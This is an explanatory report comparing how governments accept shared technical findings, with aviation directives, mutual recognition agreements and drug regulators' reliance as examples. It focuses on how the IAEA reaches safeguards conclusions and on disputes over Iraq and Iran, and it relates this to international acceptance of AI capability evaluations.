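# Precedents for Internationally Accepted Technical Findings and What They Imply for AI Testing

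## What does it mean for governments to accept a shared technical finding?

A technical finding is a statement of fact based on a stated method, such as a laboratory test, an inspection or a review of published research. Governments make many of the findings they need, but in some fields they routinely act on findings made by another country's authority or an international body.

One example comes from aviation. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched nose-down without a command and briefly lost height. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction in one of the flight-control computers as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees Airbus designs, ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its own emergency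 order the same day.

The American order, which the FAA later published in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), consists largely of an instruction to follow the European one, with four exceptions. One exception substitutes American permit rules for EASA's provision, which allows an unrepaired aircraft to make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA first determined for itself that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. The order applied to 2,007 aircraft on the US register, and the FAA thought about 550 of them might need the work. EASA has since replaced its emergency order with a new one, which clarifies the requirements and offers airlines other ways to meet them.

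### Standard, finding and decision

A standard, a finding and a decision are easy to confuse in this episode. A standard is a requirement, for instance on how an aircraft's controls must behave. A finding is a statement about whether something meets the requirement or, as with the A320, whether it has become unsafe. A decision is what an authority then does, in this case ordering that certain computers be fixed before the next flight. EASA and the FAA shared a finding, but each made its own decision under its own law.

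Governments can share any one of these without sharing the rest. Suppose two countries accept the same laboratory report that a food contains 8 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram. A country that allows 10 will admit the food and a country that allows 5 will reject it, though they agree on the facts. Countries with identical limits may still disagree because one of them distrusts the laboratory. Countries may also agree on the limit and the measurement but choose different remedies, such as a fine in one and a recall in the other.

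Official language often blurs the difference between a finding and a permission. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* on civil aviation safety defines an "airworthiness approval" as a finding that a design or product meets the applicable standards, so the term covers both the fact and the permission. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for testing and certification is clearer, because its 2020 edition added a separate entry for "decision" (ISO, 2020).

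### Mutual recognition and reciprocal acceptance

Governments can accept another party's finding to different degrees. Under mutual recognition, each party treats the other's approval as valid without repeating the work. Reciprocal acceptance is weaker, because each party uses the other's findings but still decides on approval itself and keeps the right to check them.

The United States has bilateral aviation safety agreements with countries such as France, but Congress does not ratify them and they cannot override FAA regulations. The FAA therefore had to issue its own approvals to aircraft repair shops even in those countries, as Aviation Week explained when the agency moved to change its rules. Canada was the exception, because an FAA regulation permitted mutual recognition of certificates from the Canadian regulator.

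The term "reciprocal acceptance" comes from the US–EU agreement. Under Article 4, each side accepts the other's findings of compliance and approvals, on terms set out in annexes, but does not have to accept the other's standards. Each side can still set its own level of protection, change its own rules, and act immediately against a danger, provided it informs the other within 15 days of acting. If consultation fails to resolve a disagreement about particular findings, either side can suspend acceptance of them with 30 days' written notice. Findings made before the suspension remain valid.

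Drug regulators use the term "reliance" for a form of acceptance that need not be mutual. The World Health Organization, in *Good reliance practices and examples pharmacovigilance and lot release* (2020), defines it as giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible and accountable for the decision. That weight can be nearly total. In the first half of 2024, the UK medicines regulator relied on an EU approval for 15 of the 16 authorisations it granted to products with a new active substance, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Even so, under the recognition procedure that the UK launched in January 2024, the regulator makes its own targeted assessment and may reject an application if the evidence is not robust enough, according to Chambers' legal guide *Life Sciences 2026* (2026). The legal form alone therefore shows who is accountable for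 a mistake but little about how much independent checking the regulator does.

### The record of recognition agreements

Most experience with these arrangements comes from trade in goods. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) reviewed that experience for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and its conclusions are fairly sobering.

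The term "mutual recognition" covers a wide range of arrangements. In the most ambitious, countries recognise each other's rules, so a product that is legal to sell in one is legal to sell in the other. The study identifies only two examples for goods, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both depend on unusually close economic and political ties. The ordinary mutual recognition agreement, of which the study counts more than 130, is far more modest and leaves both countries' rules unchanged. A laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country lets the product in without a second test.

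Even this has proved hard. In 1998 the United States and the EU concluded the first major agreement of the kind. Its six parts covered telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the inspection of drug factories. Political leaders and chief executives on both sides pushed for it, but by 2016 only the parts on telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility were in operation. Those two parts accounted for about a fifth of the trade the agreement was supposed to cover.

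The agreement succeeded in telecoms, where firms were already building to international standards and had strong commercial reasons to want compatible equipment. The two systems were further apart in medical devices, where the EU let manufacturers vouch for lower-risk products themselves, while the US regulator certified them all. The agreement gave regulators three years to build confidence in each other's work on devices and drug factories, and that was not enough. In electrical goods, part of the American industry also opposed the agreement because US workplace-safety certification shielded it from foreign competitors.

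When an agreement works, exporters avoid a duplicate test and reach the market sooner. The saving is probably small, since most of the cost of selling into a foreign market comes from differences between the rules themselves. Correia de Brito and her co-authors cite an estimate that puts the cost of such barriers at 21.5% for American goods entering the EU, and they reckon that repeated testing explains no more than a few percentage points of it. Regulators also learn how their counterparts work. This happened even where the 1998 agreement failed, and American and European drug and device regulators went on co-operating afterwards.

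However, recognition agreements require specialist staff and time, both before and after signature. Japan found this burden heavy enough that it preferred to approve foreign laboratories one by one, and had recognised only seven. Recognition would save the most in heavily regulated sectors, but those are also where regulators find it hardest to agree.

Correia de Brito and colleagues list several things that help these agreements work: a common international standard, a trial period, regular exchange of information, monitoring, and a procedure for disputes. Above all, regulators need to trust one another, which takes time. They also expect agreement to come more easily in new fields, where regulators' positions have not yet hardened. That is mildly encouraging for AI, though a new field is also less likely to have a common standard. Governments seldom report whether anyone uses these agreements,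 so the study relies heavily on the US–EU case, and the number of agreements signed is little evidence of how much they are used.

### Four ways of sharing the work

Saving exporters a second test is a narrow purpose. Four longer-running arrangements deal with larger risks, and they divide the work between governments differently.

In nuclear safeguards, one international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), makes the finding. Its inspectors check nuclear material, and each year the agency states whether the material stayed in peaceful use. Governments decide what to do about a bad result.

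Drug regulators agree on guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) for how companies should produce evidence about a medicine, so that the same trials can be used in many countries. Each regulator then weighs the evidence and reaches its own decision.

The aviation authority responsible for an aircraft's designer certifies the new design. Other authorities then approve it largely based on that work, but keep the power to re-examine the design themselves.

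The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and does not carry out inspections or experiments. Governments and the experts who wrote the report negotiate the wording of its summary line by line. This produces an agreed account of the science but does not oblige any government to adopt a particular policy.

### The vocabulary of AI testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do on defined tasks. For example, a tester might give a model fifty computer systems with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. Several governments have set up AI institutes, public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute that run these tests on advanced models.

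The count depends a good deal on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform its best through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten. Its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two competent testers could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model on the same task. Better tools or instructions might change either figure. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only show that the tester did not try hard enough.

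A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government is supposed to act, perhaps by delaying a release. The threshold is part of a standard, the evaluation result is a finding, and the delay is a decision. Governments could agree that a model broke into forty of the fifty systems and still disagree about whether forty is too many. National leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that September want states to explore an international institution that could, among other things, convene them when a model crosses such a threshold. This would require states to accept someone's finding that the model has crossed it.

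### Seven questions for every case

The same seven questions apply to nuclear inspectors, drug regulators, aviation authorities, climate scientists and AI testers.

1. Is there an agreed thing to measure? Laboratories can compare pesticide residues because they all mean the same thing by a milligram. "Dangerous" has no unit until somebody defines one.

2. Do the testers get access? They may need to enter a site, see raw data or handle the object itself. It matters who can refuse them, and whether they may say publicly that somebody did.

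3. Does anyone check their competence? Under the trade agreements, governments designate particular laboratories and can suspend or remove them. A tester's own assurance is a weaker basis for trust.

4. Are they independent? ISO keeps "independence" and "impartiality" as separate terms, sensibly, since a tester on a company's payroll may be fair-minded and still have something to lose. The preliminary assessment of the A320 came from the aircraft's manufacturer.

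5. Do they state how confident they are? Airbus identified the computer as a "possible" factor, and two authorities acted within hours of each other. Officials further from the engineering would want to know how much doubt the word was meant to carry.

6. Who must accept the result? A finding may bind a government by treaty, or a regulator may be free to give it weight, or it may simply be available to anyone who cares to read it.

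7. Who corrects errors, and how? When many governments rely on one finding, a mistake in it reaches all of them. Somebody needs the power to reopen it, and the duty to tell everyone who acted on it.

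## How does the IAEA conclude that a state has diverted no nuclear material?

At the end of 2025, Japan held about 213 tonnes of plutonium, most of it in fuel at its power stations. In June 2026, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in the country had remained in peaceful activities during 2025, the same conclusion it has reached for every year since 2003. These facts appear in *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果及び国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), the yearly safeguards report of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

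The IAEA's yearly finding on whether a state has diverted nuclear material is called a safeguards conclusion. Japan is a useful example because it receives more inspection than any other country. It accounts for more than a fifth of the days IAEA inspectors spend on inspections worldwide, according to a briefing its Nuclear Regulation Authority gave to nuclear operators, *保障措置実施に係る事業者連絡会* (2026).

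The IAEA looks for signs of diversion (the removal of material from peaceful use) in the places where it would leave them, because inspectors cannot prove directly that nothing was taken. If the search was thorough enough and found no such signs, the IAEA concludes that the material remained in peaceful use. Much of the procedure therefore concerns how thorough the search must be.

Two legal agreements determine how much the IAEA can check in a state. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state must declare all its nuclear material and let the IAEA verify the declaration. States such as Japan also have an additional protocol, which obliges them to report related activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment, and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice.

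### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

Inspectors need to know how large a loss they are trying to detect, and the IAEA measures this in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out. It allows for material wasted in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

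The IAEA also sets timeliness goals, which state how quickly it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium already separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
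| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share.

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. Plutonium metal would take about seven to ten days, and pure plutonium oxide one to three weeks. Spent fuel would take one to three months, because the state would first have to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive rods. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, which could take from three months to a year. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) restates the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium.

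Some critics think the quantities are far too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium have no sound technical basis and should be cut by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. If the critics are right, a skilled designer could make about eight weapons from the amount the IAEA counts as enough for one. The IAEA has kept its values, which at least give all inspectors and governments a common unit.

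### Declarations and inspections

The year's work starts with accounting reports. In 2025 Japan's 2,177 licensed users of nuclear material, from power companies to small laboratories, sent the regulator 4,958 of them. These included 571 reports of changes in stock, 318 balances for a completed accounting period and 319 itemised lists of what was physically present. The regulator sent the reports required by the IAEA to the foreign ministry, which passed them to the agency.

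Japan also inspects its own plants. In 2025, the regulator's staff spent 144 person-days on safeguards inspections, some of them alongside IAEA inspectors, and a designated inspection body, the Nuclear Material Control Center, spent another 1,810. This reduces the IAEA's work somewhat, but the IAEA still has to check for itself because Japan is the party under examination.

An IAEA inspector compares a plant's records with the state's reports, counts the items in store and measures a random sample of them. The sample is random because a thief who could predict it would know which containers were safe to empty. Suppose a store holds 300 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. Anyone who wants 8 kg must empty at least eight cans. If the inspector measures 94 cans, fewer than a third of the total, the chance of missing all eight empty ones is roughly (1 − 94/300)⁸, or 5%, which leaves about a 95%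 chance of discovering the theft.

A cleverer thief would take 27 grams from every can. Each can would then be less than 3% short, and the inspector would need a precise measurement to notice.

Inspectors make other visits to check whether the state's declaration is complete. They compare the layout of a plant with the design the state submitted, because an undeclared pipe could carry material past every measuring point. Under the additional protocol, they can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. The Japanese regulator counted 114 visits of these two kinds in 2025. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verification visits worldwide in 2025.

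### Material accounting

Counting works well for fuel assemblies, which are large metal objects with serial numbers, but poorly in a reprocessing plant. Operators there dissolve spent fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium. The material moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid and leaves as a powder, so the operators have to measure it, and every measurement has some error.

The accounts rest on one formula:

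material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and ships out 7,950 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If the final stocktaking finds 530 kg, then 20 kg is unaccounted for. That is two and a half significant quantities, but it may not indicate diversion. The difference is hardly ever exactly zero even when nothing has been diverted, because some plutonium sticks to the pipes or goes out with the waste, and the instruments are never perfect.

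How much the result means depends on the size of the measurement error. When a plant of this type closes its accounts, the IAEA expects a standard deviation (the usual measure of typical error) of about 1%, or 80 kg on 8,000 kg. If nobody has taken any material, the result will fall within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three.

The IAEA must then choose the result at which it raises an alarm. If it tolerates a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is taken, the alarm level must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 132 kg. Suppose someone has taken 132 kg. Measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it, so the alarm would go off only half the time. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations higher. The smallest loss that accounting reliably detects is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg,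 which is 33 significant quantities.

Smaller thefts are very hard to detect. If someone took exactly 8 kg over the year, the alarm would have about a 6% chance of going off, compared with 5% if nobody took anything. Detecting 8 kg with 95% confidence would require a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the year's plutonium, which is far smaller than plant instruments can achieve.

The example is close to the real case of Rokkasho, where Japan is building a reprocessing plant that would separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* warns that dozens of bombs' worth of material could go missing from large commercial plants each year without detection, and the arithmetic supports this for accounting alone. The paper also argues that the response to discrepancies at plutonium plants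 in Japan and Europe was far from timely, and that the IAEA was reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as more serious. Either a theft or a badly calibrated tank can cause an alarm, so somebody has to investigate, and the investigation can easily take longer than the one-month goal.

### More frequent balances

One remedy is to close the accounts more often, such as every month. The plant in the example handles about 667 kg a month, and a 1% error on that is 6.7 kg. The smallest loss the IAEA can reliably detect then falls to about 22 kg, and the IAEA learns of it within weeks.

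However, if each of the twelve monthly tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a plant that has diverted nothing will have at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Bringing the yearly figure back to 5% requires a higher alarm level, which raises the smallest detectable loss in any month to about 28 kg, still far below 264 kg.

The calculation is also somewhat optimistic. For the yearly balance, the operator can stop the plant and clean out the equipment, but a monthly balance has to include an estimate of the material still in the pipes, which adds error. Some errors also repeat. If a tank reads 1% high in January, it will probably read 1% high in February, and over a year these errors add up instead of cancelling out. Frequent balances are therefore good at catching a sudden theft but much worse at catching someone who takes a little every month.

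### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras help to fill the gap because they do not depend on weighing anything. If an inspector measures a container, seals it and finds the seal intact a year later, the earlier measurement still holds and nobody needs to open the container again. Cameras serve the same purpose for a whole room. Radiation monitors at the exits can detect plutonium leaving, including amounts too small to show up in the yearly accounts. Xinhua reports that the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025.

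At the Fukushima Daiichi power station, surveillance has largely replaced accounting because fuel melted in three reactors in 2011 and can't be counted or weighed in the normal way. Cameras and radiation monitors run continuously at the three units, and inspectors carry out extra checks on the site. On that basis, the Nuclear Regulation Authority reported that nobody had removed nuclear material from the units without declaring it. This finding is narrower than a measured balance because it doesn't establish how much fuel is there.

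The Rokkasho plant will use several methods at once. Shimizu (2026), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, mentioned unattended measuring equipment and an on-site laboratory that Japan and the IAEA operate jointly. Because of this laboratory, inspectors do not have to wait for samples to reach the IAEA's own laboratories in Austria.

If any of these devices fails or an inspector loses access, the IAEA no longer knows that the material stayed in place and has to measure it again.

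### Environmental samples and the laboratory network

Inspectors take two kinds of sample. The first is a small amount of the nuclear material itself, which a laboratory analyses to check the operator's figures. In 2025 the Nuclear Material Control Center analysed 169 such samples for Japan's own inspections and compared the results with what the plants had declared. Japan and the IAEA found no difference that mattered for safeguards.

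The second kind, the environmental sample, is used to detect activities that a state has not declared. An inspector wipes surfaces in and around a building with small cotton cloths. Work with uranium or plutonium scatters particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and even careful cleaning rarely removes all of them. A laboratory can pick out a single particle and measure its proportions of different isotopes (forms of the same element with different atomic weights). If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 5% and a particle from the plant is 60% uranium-235, the state has to explain the discrepancy.

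Environmental samples are more useful for identifying questions to investigate than for answering them, because the particles they contain may have an innocent explanation. Second-hand equipment, for example, can carry particles from the country that used it before, and inspectors cannot tell from chemistry alone how a particle arrived.

The result from a single cloth can matter a great deal, so the IAEA uses more than one laboratory. It has its own at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and has approved roughly two dozen others in countries including the United States, Russia, China, France and Japan. Inspectors take several cloths at each location. Staff at Seibersdorf screen them for radioactivity, replace the labels with codes that conceal their origin, and send cloths from the same set to different laboratories. They keep at least one cloth in reserve. If two laboratories disagree, the IAEA can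 ask a third.

One member of this network is a laboratory of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a government research organisation. The laboratory analysed 66 environmental samples from around the world for the IAEA in 2025.

Before approving a laboratory, the IAEA sends it samples whose composition the agency already knows and checks whether its results are accurate enough. After approval, the IAEA mixes more known samples in with the real ones. The analysts cannot tell which are which, so they cannot take special care over the tests. The laboratories also all analyse the same material in joint exercises and compare their results. A government that wanted to dispute a finding would therefore have to argue that laboratories in different countries, perhaps including a friendly one, had made the same mistake without knowing whose sample they had.

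### Evaluating the state as a whole

Each check described so far covers a particular place or batch of material. A state could pass all of them and still have a secret plant elsewhere. The IAEA therefore assigns each state a team of agency staff, called a state evaluation group, which considers everything the agency knows about that state.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the procedure for states with the strongest kind of conclusion. Under this procedure, which the agency finished revising in 2024, it first works out every plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon. A country with power reactors might take spent fuel and extract the plutonium in a hidden plant. A country with an enrichment plant might misuse it, or build a second one in secret.

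The group then estimates how long each route would take. The IAEA has defined a model secret facility with standard processing times, so that groups working on different countries start from the same assumptions. Experts from the European Commission and thirteen countries, including Russia and the United States, helped define it. A route is "near term" if the state could complete it in two years or less, "medium term" if it would take between two and five years, and "long term" if it would take more than five.

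Short routes and those involving the most sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, receive the most attention. For each step on a route, the group sets a target for how well the IAEA should be able to detect it, then chooses inspections and other measures to meet that target. A single visit can serve several targets. To look for undeclared steps, the IAEA uses its wider access under the additional protocol, and its analysts in Vienna study satellite images and other information. The analysts also periodically reassess what the state's engineers are capable of building.

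The resulting plan goes through several levels of senior management and a safeguards department committee before the head of the department approves it. By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 states. The average number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, so the revised method mainly shifted effort towards the more worrying routes.

The IAEA considers the results consistent and reproducible. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust, because the plans for individual states are confidential. Some governments have also worried that judging each state as a whole gives the agency too much discretion. The IAEA replies that it applies the same standards everywhere, and that it treats states differently because their technical abilities and legal obligations differ.

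At the end of the year, the group checks whether the evidence is consistent. The state's reports should agree with the inspectors' measurements, and its declared imports should match what the exporting countries reported. Satellite images should show no buildings that the declarations don't explain. If something is inconsistent, the IAEA asks the state about it and may request another visit. The group then proposes a conclusion, and more senior staff in the department review it.

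All these reviewers work for the IAEA, and no outside body repeats the evaluation the way a second laboratory repeats the analysis of a sample. The judgement that combines all the evidence therefore gets less independent checking than many of the measurements it is based on.

### The report to the Board

Each June the Director General sends the year's results to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member governments. The report opens with a short statement of the conclusions, followed by background and then the details. The full report normally stays restricted, but parts of it can be released. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019), for instance, the Director General invited the Board to authorise releasing the statement, its background and a summary.

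The Board discussed the report for 2025 at its meeting of 8–12 June 2026, where governments praised the inspectors and criticised one another. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), Australia asked for the statement to be published, and the IAEA published it that month. The Board does not vote on whether the conclusion for each country is correct, because the IAEA's staff make that judgement.

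### The grades of conclusion

The IAEA gives different states different levels of assurance. The strongest is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state, declared or undeclared, remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It draws this conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol.

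The next grade covers declared material only. It leaves open whether the state has other material that it never mentioned.

The counts for 2024 come from the IAEA, and those for 2025 from the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

| Conclusion | States, 2024 | States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) | 75 | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; additional protocol in force | 61 | 63 |
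| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; no additional protocol in force | 31 | 32 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities at some facilities only | 0 | 1 |
| No conclusion, because of an old small quantities protocol | 15 | 11 |
| Selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | 5 |
| Specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 190 | 190 |

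Iran is the only state with a partial conclusion, where the IAEA could not verify material at facilities hit by military attacks in June 2025. The totals exclude North Korea, where the IAEA carried out no safeguards work, and three parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had no safeguards agreement in force. Two of those three, Guinea and Somalia, brought agreements into force in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The totals also exclude Taiwan, for which the IAEA drew the broader conclusion.

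Only 75 of the 190 states, or about 39%, received the broader conclusion, which is probably what most people have in mind when they hear that a country has passed its nuclear inspections. The 63 states in the second row have accepted the wider access, but the IAEA has not finished assessing whether they have undeclared material, so they are not necessarily under suspicion. Morocco first received the broader conclusion for 2024.

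Circumstances outside a state's control can prevent the IAEA from drawing the broader conclusion. The European Union told the Board that this had happened again in Ukraine, where the agency was unable to verify some declared material. The IAEA still drew the narrower conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 and found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern.

For the five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), the conclusion covers only material under safeguards at selected facilities. Their agreements also allow them to withdraw material from safeguards. A finding of no diversion in the United States therefore provides no information about its weapons programme.

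### Small quantities protocols

Most of the eleven states with no conclusion have little or no nuclear material. In 1974 the IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol to spare such states a burden that seemed pointless. A state that signed it kept its comprehensive agreement, but the protocol suspended most of the detailed obligations as long as the state's nuclear material stayed below certain limits.

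The original text was too permissive. It suspended the state's duty to send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out verification in the country. The agency had to take the state's word that there was almost nothing to inspect. One of the limits was ten tonnes of natural uranium, which the IAEA treats as a significant quantity.

In 2005 the Board decided that the original protocol was a weakness in the system, and it approved a revised text that restored both the initial report and the right to inspect. The IAEA needed each state's agreement to make the change. It reported that by June 2025, 86 states had the revised version in force and 13 still had the original. Others gave up their protocols altogether. Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power stations, did so in 2024.

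For nearly two decades after the Board's decision, the IAEA continued to draw conclusions for states that kept the old text. It stopped with its statement for 2024, according to a JAEA review of safeguards. The agency explained that it could no longer reach a credible conclusion about these states without an initial report or a right to verify, and that they had had ample time to change.

Fifteen countries lost their conclusion that year because the earlier conclusions had rested on very little evidence, which the IAEA took a long time to acknowledge, and not because anything suspicious had happened. The change has also put some pressure on the states concerned. Australia and the European Union both urged the remaining ones to amend or give up their protocols at the June 2026 Board meeting.

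## When have states disputed or ignored the IAEA's findings?

As far as is known, the IAEA did little harm by drawing conclusions about small states on thin evidence. The stakes were higher in Iraq and Iran, where its work fell short in three ways. Before 1991, inspectors verified the material Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons programme. In 2003, they correctly reported that they had found no sign of a revived programme, and the United States and its allies invaded anyway. Since June 2025, inspectors have been unable to say what has happened to Iran's enriched uranium because they cannot get to it.

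### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its most sensitive declared material was highly enriched uranium fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, a large nuclear centre near Baghdad. Inspectors visited about twice a year and accounted for the fuel each time, including in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the IAEA did not know about. They were building calutrons, which separate uranium-235 with large electromagnets, and developing centrifuges for the same purpose. Inspectors normally went only to agreed points in declared buildings, so they could walk past undeclared equipment on their way to the fuel store. After the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash programme to make one weapon from the declared fuel. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and inspectors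 later accounted for the fuel.

The 1991 ceasefire terms gave the IAEA far wider access, and it uncovered Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme within months, partly because the United States and other governments shared intelligence on where to look. The agency's earlier conclusions were correct but covered only declared material. Governments had mistakenly taken them as reassurance about Iraq as a whole.

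The Board then changed the rules on new plants. States had been able to wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived to submit a plant's design, but since 1992 the Board has asked them to submit it as soon as they decide to build. Iran is now the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not follow this rule, according to the IAEA's 4 June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

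The larger change was the additional protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can enter any of them at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. These rules would have covered the hidden work at Tuwaitha, though not necessarily the work at secret sites elsewhere. The protocol is voluntary, so a state that wants to hide nuclear work can decline it.

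### Iraq in 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 with the right to enter any site without notice. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that inspectors had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites and had so far found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

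ElBaradei also rejected two important parts of the American case. The United States believed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to make centrifuges, but the IAEA found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything except rockets. Governments had given the agency letters that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The agency compared these with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that the letters were not authentic.

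Nine days later, US Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing. The agency's failure before 1991 had become a reason to disbelieve it, although inspectors now had much wider access and had spent most of the 1990s dismantling the programme they had missed. The invasion began on 20 March. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that there was no sign of a concerted effort to restart it.

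Many governments had accepted the IAEA's finding. France, Germany and Russia wanted inspections to continue. The United States and Britain could not win enough support for a Security Council resolution authorising force, and went to war without one. The nuclear finding also covered only part of the dispute, since a separate UN body was looking for chemical and biological weapons and had not reached as firm a conclusion.

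### The 2025 report on Iran

Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. The IAEA records that Iran applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021. During the second period, inspectors visited three places that Iran had never declared: Turquzabad, a storage site in Tehran, in 2019, and Varamin and Marivan in 2020. They found particles of man-made uranium at all three, which Iran could not explain to the agency's satisfaction. In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full account of these issues, and he delivered it on 31 May 2025.

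The IAEA concluded that three locations, and possibly others, had belonged to an undeclared Iranian nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) give the details in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. In 2003, Iran used natural uranium at Lavisan-Shian to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. That year it also carried out four explosive tests at Marivan with full-scale implosion systems, which compress a bomb's core. The uranium for the neutron sources came from about 10 kg of undeclared metal. The IAEA could not determine whether Iran had used up that metal, mixed it with declared material or still had it.

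Ten kilograms of natural uranium is only a thousandth of a significant quantity. It matters because of what Iran did with it and because Iran never declared it.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasised that the agency had also found "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared, structured programme. The association agreed that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement but warned that a Board resolution could wreck the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. Albright and his co-authors thought the IAEA report justified referring Iran to the Security Council. They disagreed mainly about what governments should do, and much less about the facts.

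### Intelligence and judgement

Iran sent a formal reply, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It objected that the main assessments came from a "third party", which it identified as Israel, and questioned the authenticity of photographs of supposed neutron detectors. It blamed sabotage for the uranium particles and argued that the agency was reopening matters the Board had closed in 2015. The Arms Control Association found this last argument unconvincing, because Iran still has to account for its nuclear material regardless of how the inquiry into past weapons work ended.

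Iran's complaint is part of an older dispute about evaluating each state as a whole. Russia began to press the issue in 2012, and countries including Argentina and Brazil also had questions. Inspectors had limited room for opinion when they mainly compared measurements with a state's records, but a state evaluation group has to decide which routes to a weapon are plausible and which information to believe. Some of that information comes from national intelligence services, and only a few countries have large ones. The state under suspicion may never see the original documents, so it has little chance to prove them false. Russia and other critics feared that the agency could pursue intelligence about one country and overlook similar material about another.

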